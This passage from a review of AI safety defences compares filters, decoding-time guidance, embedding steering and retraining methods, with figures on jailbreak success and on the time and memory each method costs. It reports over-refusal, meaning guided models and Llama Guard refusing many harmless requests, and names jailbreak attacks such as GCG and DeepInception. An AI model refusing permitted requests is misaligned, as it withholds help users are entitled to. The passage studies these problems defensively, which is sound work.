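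Style may be only part of the explanation, because rephrasing also replaces DirectRefusal's single fixed thought with varied reasoning. On STAR-1, whose examples already had careful reasoning, rephrasing raised accuracy only from 40.7% to 44.1%. Xie and colleagues didn't test for over-refusal.

*SAVeR²* changes the training procedure instead. Each training step combines a change to the model's parameters that improves safety with one that improves reasoning. If the two conflict, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety change. For example, if reasoning improves in the direction (0, 1) and the safety change is (1, −1), the method reduces the safety change to (1, 0).

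To a first approximation, the safety change then can't harm performance on the reasoning examples used in that step. Performance can still decline as the effects ignored by the approximation add up, or on kinds of problems missing from the training data. On models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, the paper reports better safety and less over-refusal than earlier training methods, with no loss of general reasoning.

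In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied the reverse effect, whether training a model to reason makes it less safe, so their seemingly contrary conclusion is about a different question. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions raised the share of harmful responses by an average of 25 percentage points, but reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers, didn't raise it on average.

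On 1,000 harmful prompts, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model gave harmful responses 9.9% of the time before reinforcement learning and 15.7% afterwards. The average stayed low despite this increase, partly because mathematics models that started out very unsafe became safer. The 15.7% rate is still far below the 50.3% for s1.1-32B, which other researchers built from the same chat model by supervised fine-tuning. Developers who use reinforcement learning may therefore have less safety to restore, but Cho and colleagues didn't test how restoring it would affect usefulness.

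Guidance can avoid most of the safety tax on easy problems. In the SafeSpec tests described earlier, SafeDecoding lowered the GSM8K accuracy of two large reasoning models by only one or two points, though it made both refuse many more harmless requests. Most of the tests that produced the safety tax figures are harder than GSM8K, such as those on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. A fair comparison would use those harder tests to compare a guided model with one retrained using a newer method.

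### Filtering requests and replies

A filter reads the request, the reply or both, and returns a fixed refusal if it finds a problem. It doesn't change the replies it passes, so it can't introduce a wrong digit into a calculation. When it makes a mistake, it either lets through an entire harmful reply or blocks an entire useful one.

Simple filters did badly in Xu and colleagues' original SafeDecoding experiments. A filter that blocks prompts with unusually high perplexity stopped every GCG prompt on Vicuna, because those prompts contain unnatural text, but it had no effect on the other five attacks. Self-Exam, in which the model checks its own reply, let through 88% of DeepInception attacks on Vicuna. On Llama 2, it blocked so many ordinary answers that the MT-Bench score fell from 6.38 to 1.31, compared with 6.07 with SafeDecoding.

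Llama Guard, a model trained specifically to classify unsafe text, is a stronger competitor. Chawla and colleagues compared it with AlignBeam on the untuned Llama 3.1 8B, counting refusals by stock phrases. HarmBench and AdvBench contain harmful requests, while the other two sets contain harmless ones:

| Defence | HarmBench refused | AdvBench refused | OR-Bench-Hard refused | JBB-Benign refused |
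|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 17.5% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| AlignBeam | 79.6% | 94.4% | 22.3% | 26.0% |
| Llama Guard on requests | 98.2% | 99.4% | 34.5% | 38.0% |
| Llama Guard on replies | 98.2% | 99.4% | 34.6% | 39.0% |
| Fixed refusal opening | 82.0% | 97.7% | 23.7% | 29.0% |

The Llama Guard filter blocked more harmful requests than AlignBeam but added about twice as many needless refusals on OR-Bench-Hard. Phrase matching overstates the safety gap because it misses some of AlignBeam's refusals. When a judge model checked the HarmBench responses for harmful content, AlignBeam failed on 14 of 167 (91.6% safe), while Llama Guard failed on two when it screened requests (98.8%) and one when it screened replies (99.4%).

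In the last row of the table, the program began every reply with "I cannot comply with that request because" and let the base model continue. This did slightly better than AlignBeam on both harmful sets without a second model, so handling these prompts requires little from an expert. The over-refusal rates in this row are misleading, though. The opening contains one of the stock phrases, so the scoring program must have ignored it, but a user would see every reply start with a refusal. The case for an expert therefore depends mostly on how it handles harmless requests.

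Few companies would offer an untuned model to the public. In a more realistic test, Chawla and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on questions about wealth management. The fine-tuning lowered the share of safe responses on Sorry-Bench, a broad set of harmful requests, from 83.6% to 75.7%, and AlignBeam raised it to 85.0%. On 900 harmful medical requests to a separate medical model, AlignBeam raised the share of safe responses from 77.3% to 96.8%.

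But guidance made the wealth-management model less safe against WildJailbreak's disguised requests, where safe responses fell from 81.4% to 62.9%. The guided model also refused 53% of the harmless requests in JBB-Benign. A filter could also have caused needless refusals, but it couldn't have made a safe reply harmful, because it can only replace a reply with a fixed refusal.

A filter's score can also steer the model. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) adjusts the prompt's input embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model reads in place of words. The method tries small random changes to these numbers, scores the resulting replies with OpenAI's moderation service, and moves the embeddings in the direction that lowers the harm score. In a test of 2,000 adversarial requests to Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the number of flagged replies from 218 to zero.

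That zero is less impressive than it sounds, because the same service both guided the changes and judged the result. Blocking every flagged reply would also have achieved it. Unlike blocking, the method can produce a useful answer, but it takes 8 to 29 seconds for each prompt that needs the procedure.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have described

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a filtering system that uses classifiers trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. One classifier checks the request, and another scores the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of adversarial prompts from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

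The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), runs a lightweight check on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more compute. Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. That rate can't be compared directly with AlignBeam's 22.3% on OR-Bench-Hard, because ordinary traffic contains few requests that look harmful. But it shows that filters needn't be as overcautious as Llama Guard was in the AlignBeam tests, at least when they target a narrow class of severe harms.

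*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI training method that rewards a model for the safety and helpfulness of its answers, instead of teaching it to choose between answering and refusing. The reward is the product of the safety and helpfulness scores, so an unsafe answer gets little reward however helpful it is, while a safe partial answer can still get some. OpenAI used this method for GPT-5, which gave safer and more helpful answers than the earlier model o3 on requests that could serve either a good or a bad purpose.

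Safe partial answers are hard to produce with the experts described so far. Training an expert on refusals can help it make "Sorry" more likely, but that training doesn't teach it to explain the general chemistry of a reaction while leaving out the dangerous quantities. A small expert may not have learned the chemistry.

None of these three papers describes a safety expert that changes next-token probabilities. A company that controls its own training has less need for guidance during generation, because it can train the desired behavior into the base model and can update a separate classifier without affecting ordinary answers.

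### What each approach costs to run

These are the reported times relative to the same model without a defence:

| Method | Relative time | Measured per |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.71–0.92 | Token |
| Retrained model | 1.00 | Token |
| SafeDecoding | 1.03–1.07 | Token |
| Self-Exam | 1.18–1.45 | Token |
| AlignBeam, one reply | About 2 | Response |
| Llama Guard, in the AlignBeam tests | 3.9–6.0 | Response |
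| AlignBeam, three replies | 4.6–6.6 | Response |

SafeDecoding adds little computation because it guides only two tokens. SSD saves time through speculative decoding, and it saved the most on Llama 2 13B, the largest base model. Wang and colleagues compared SSD with ordinary generation, so a service that already uses speculative decoding would gain less or might even slow down.

Most of AlignBeam's extra time comes from writing three complete replies. The Llama Guard figures probably overstate how much time a filter adds, because Chawla and colleagues ran it in the same three-reply program. Even the fixed refusal opening took 2.4 to 3.2 times as long as no defence, although adding a few words to a reply requires almost no computation. The test program or longer replies must account for much of that slowdown.

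The expert takes up memory as well as time, and its size relative to the base model varies widely. SSD's expert adds about 8% to the parameters of a 13-billion-parameter model, and AlignBeam's adds nearly 40% to those of an 8-billion-parameter one. SafeDecoding's expert takes much less memory because it is a LoRA fine-tune of the base model.

Retraining adds no computation during generation, and light fine-tuning itself takes little. For *Safety Tax*, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples took 10 to 15 minutes on eight H200 processors, or at most two processor-hours. If guidance slowed generation by 3%, a service that keeps 100 processors busy would use about 72 extra processor-hours a day. Saving computation is therefore a poor reason to choose guidance over light fine-tuning. Better reasons are the damage that fine-tuning can do and the work of retesting the model.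 *SAVeR²* needs far more computation than light fine-tuning, because the model must generate several replies to each training prompt and a strong language model must grade them.

### Who can use guidance

The approaches differ in the access they require:

| Approach | What the operator needs from the base model |
|---|---|
| Filter | The text of requests and replies |
| Changing the input embeddings | The ability to submit embeddings in place of text |
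| Guidance | Next-token probabilities at every guided step |
| Retraining | The weights, or a fine-tuning service from the provider |

A customer who receives only finished text from a commercial service can filter that text but can't guide the model as it generates. Saglam and Kalogerias note that their method also works only where the operator can access the embeddings, as with open-weight models.

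Most guidance methods also require an expert that shares the base model's vocabulary. SafeDecoding gets one by fine-tuning the base model, while SSD needs a small model that already uses the same tokens, such as TinyLlama for Llama 2 or a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 for Llama 3.1. AlignBeam avoids this requirement by translating between vocabularies.

Guidance is therefore most useful to organisations that run open-weight models they didn't train. For example, a hospital using a fine-tuned medical model may lack the original training data, and further fine-tuning could weaken the medical skills it chose the model for. A filter is easier to try first, since it needs only text and doesn't change the answers it approves.

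If that filter blocks too many legitimate questions about drugs or overdoses, the hospital could relax it and use a well-calibrated expert to guide replies to the questions it then lets through. Chawla and colleagues tested guidance and filtering only separately, so the hospital would have to test the combination on its own questions. That test should include disguised harmful requests, because guidance made the wealth-management model less safe on those.
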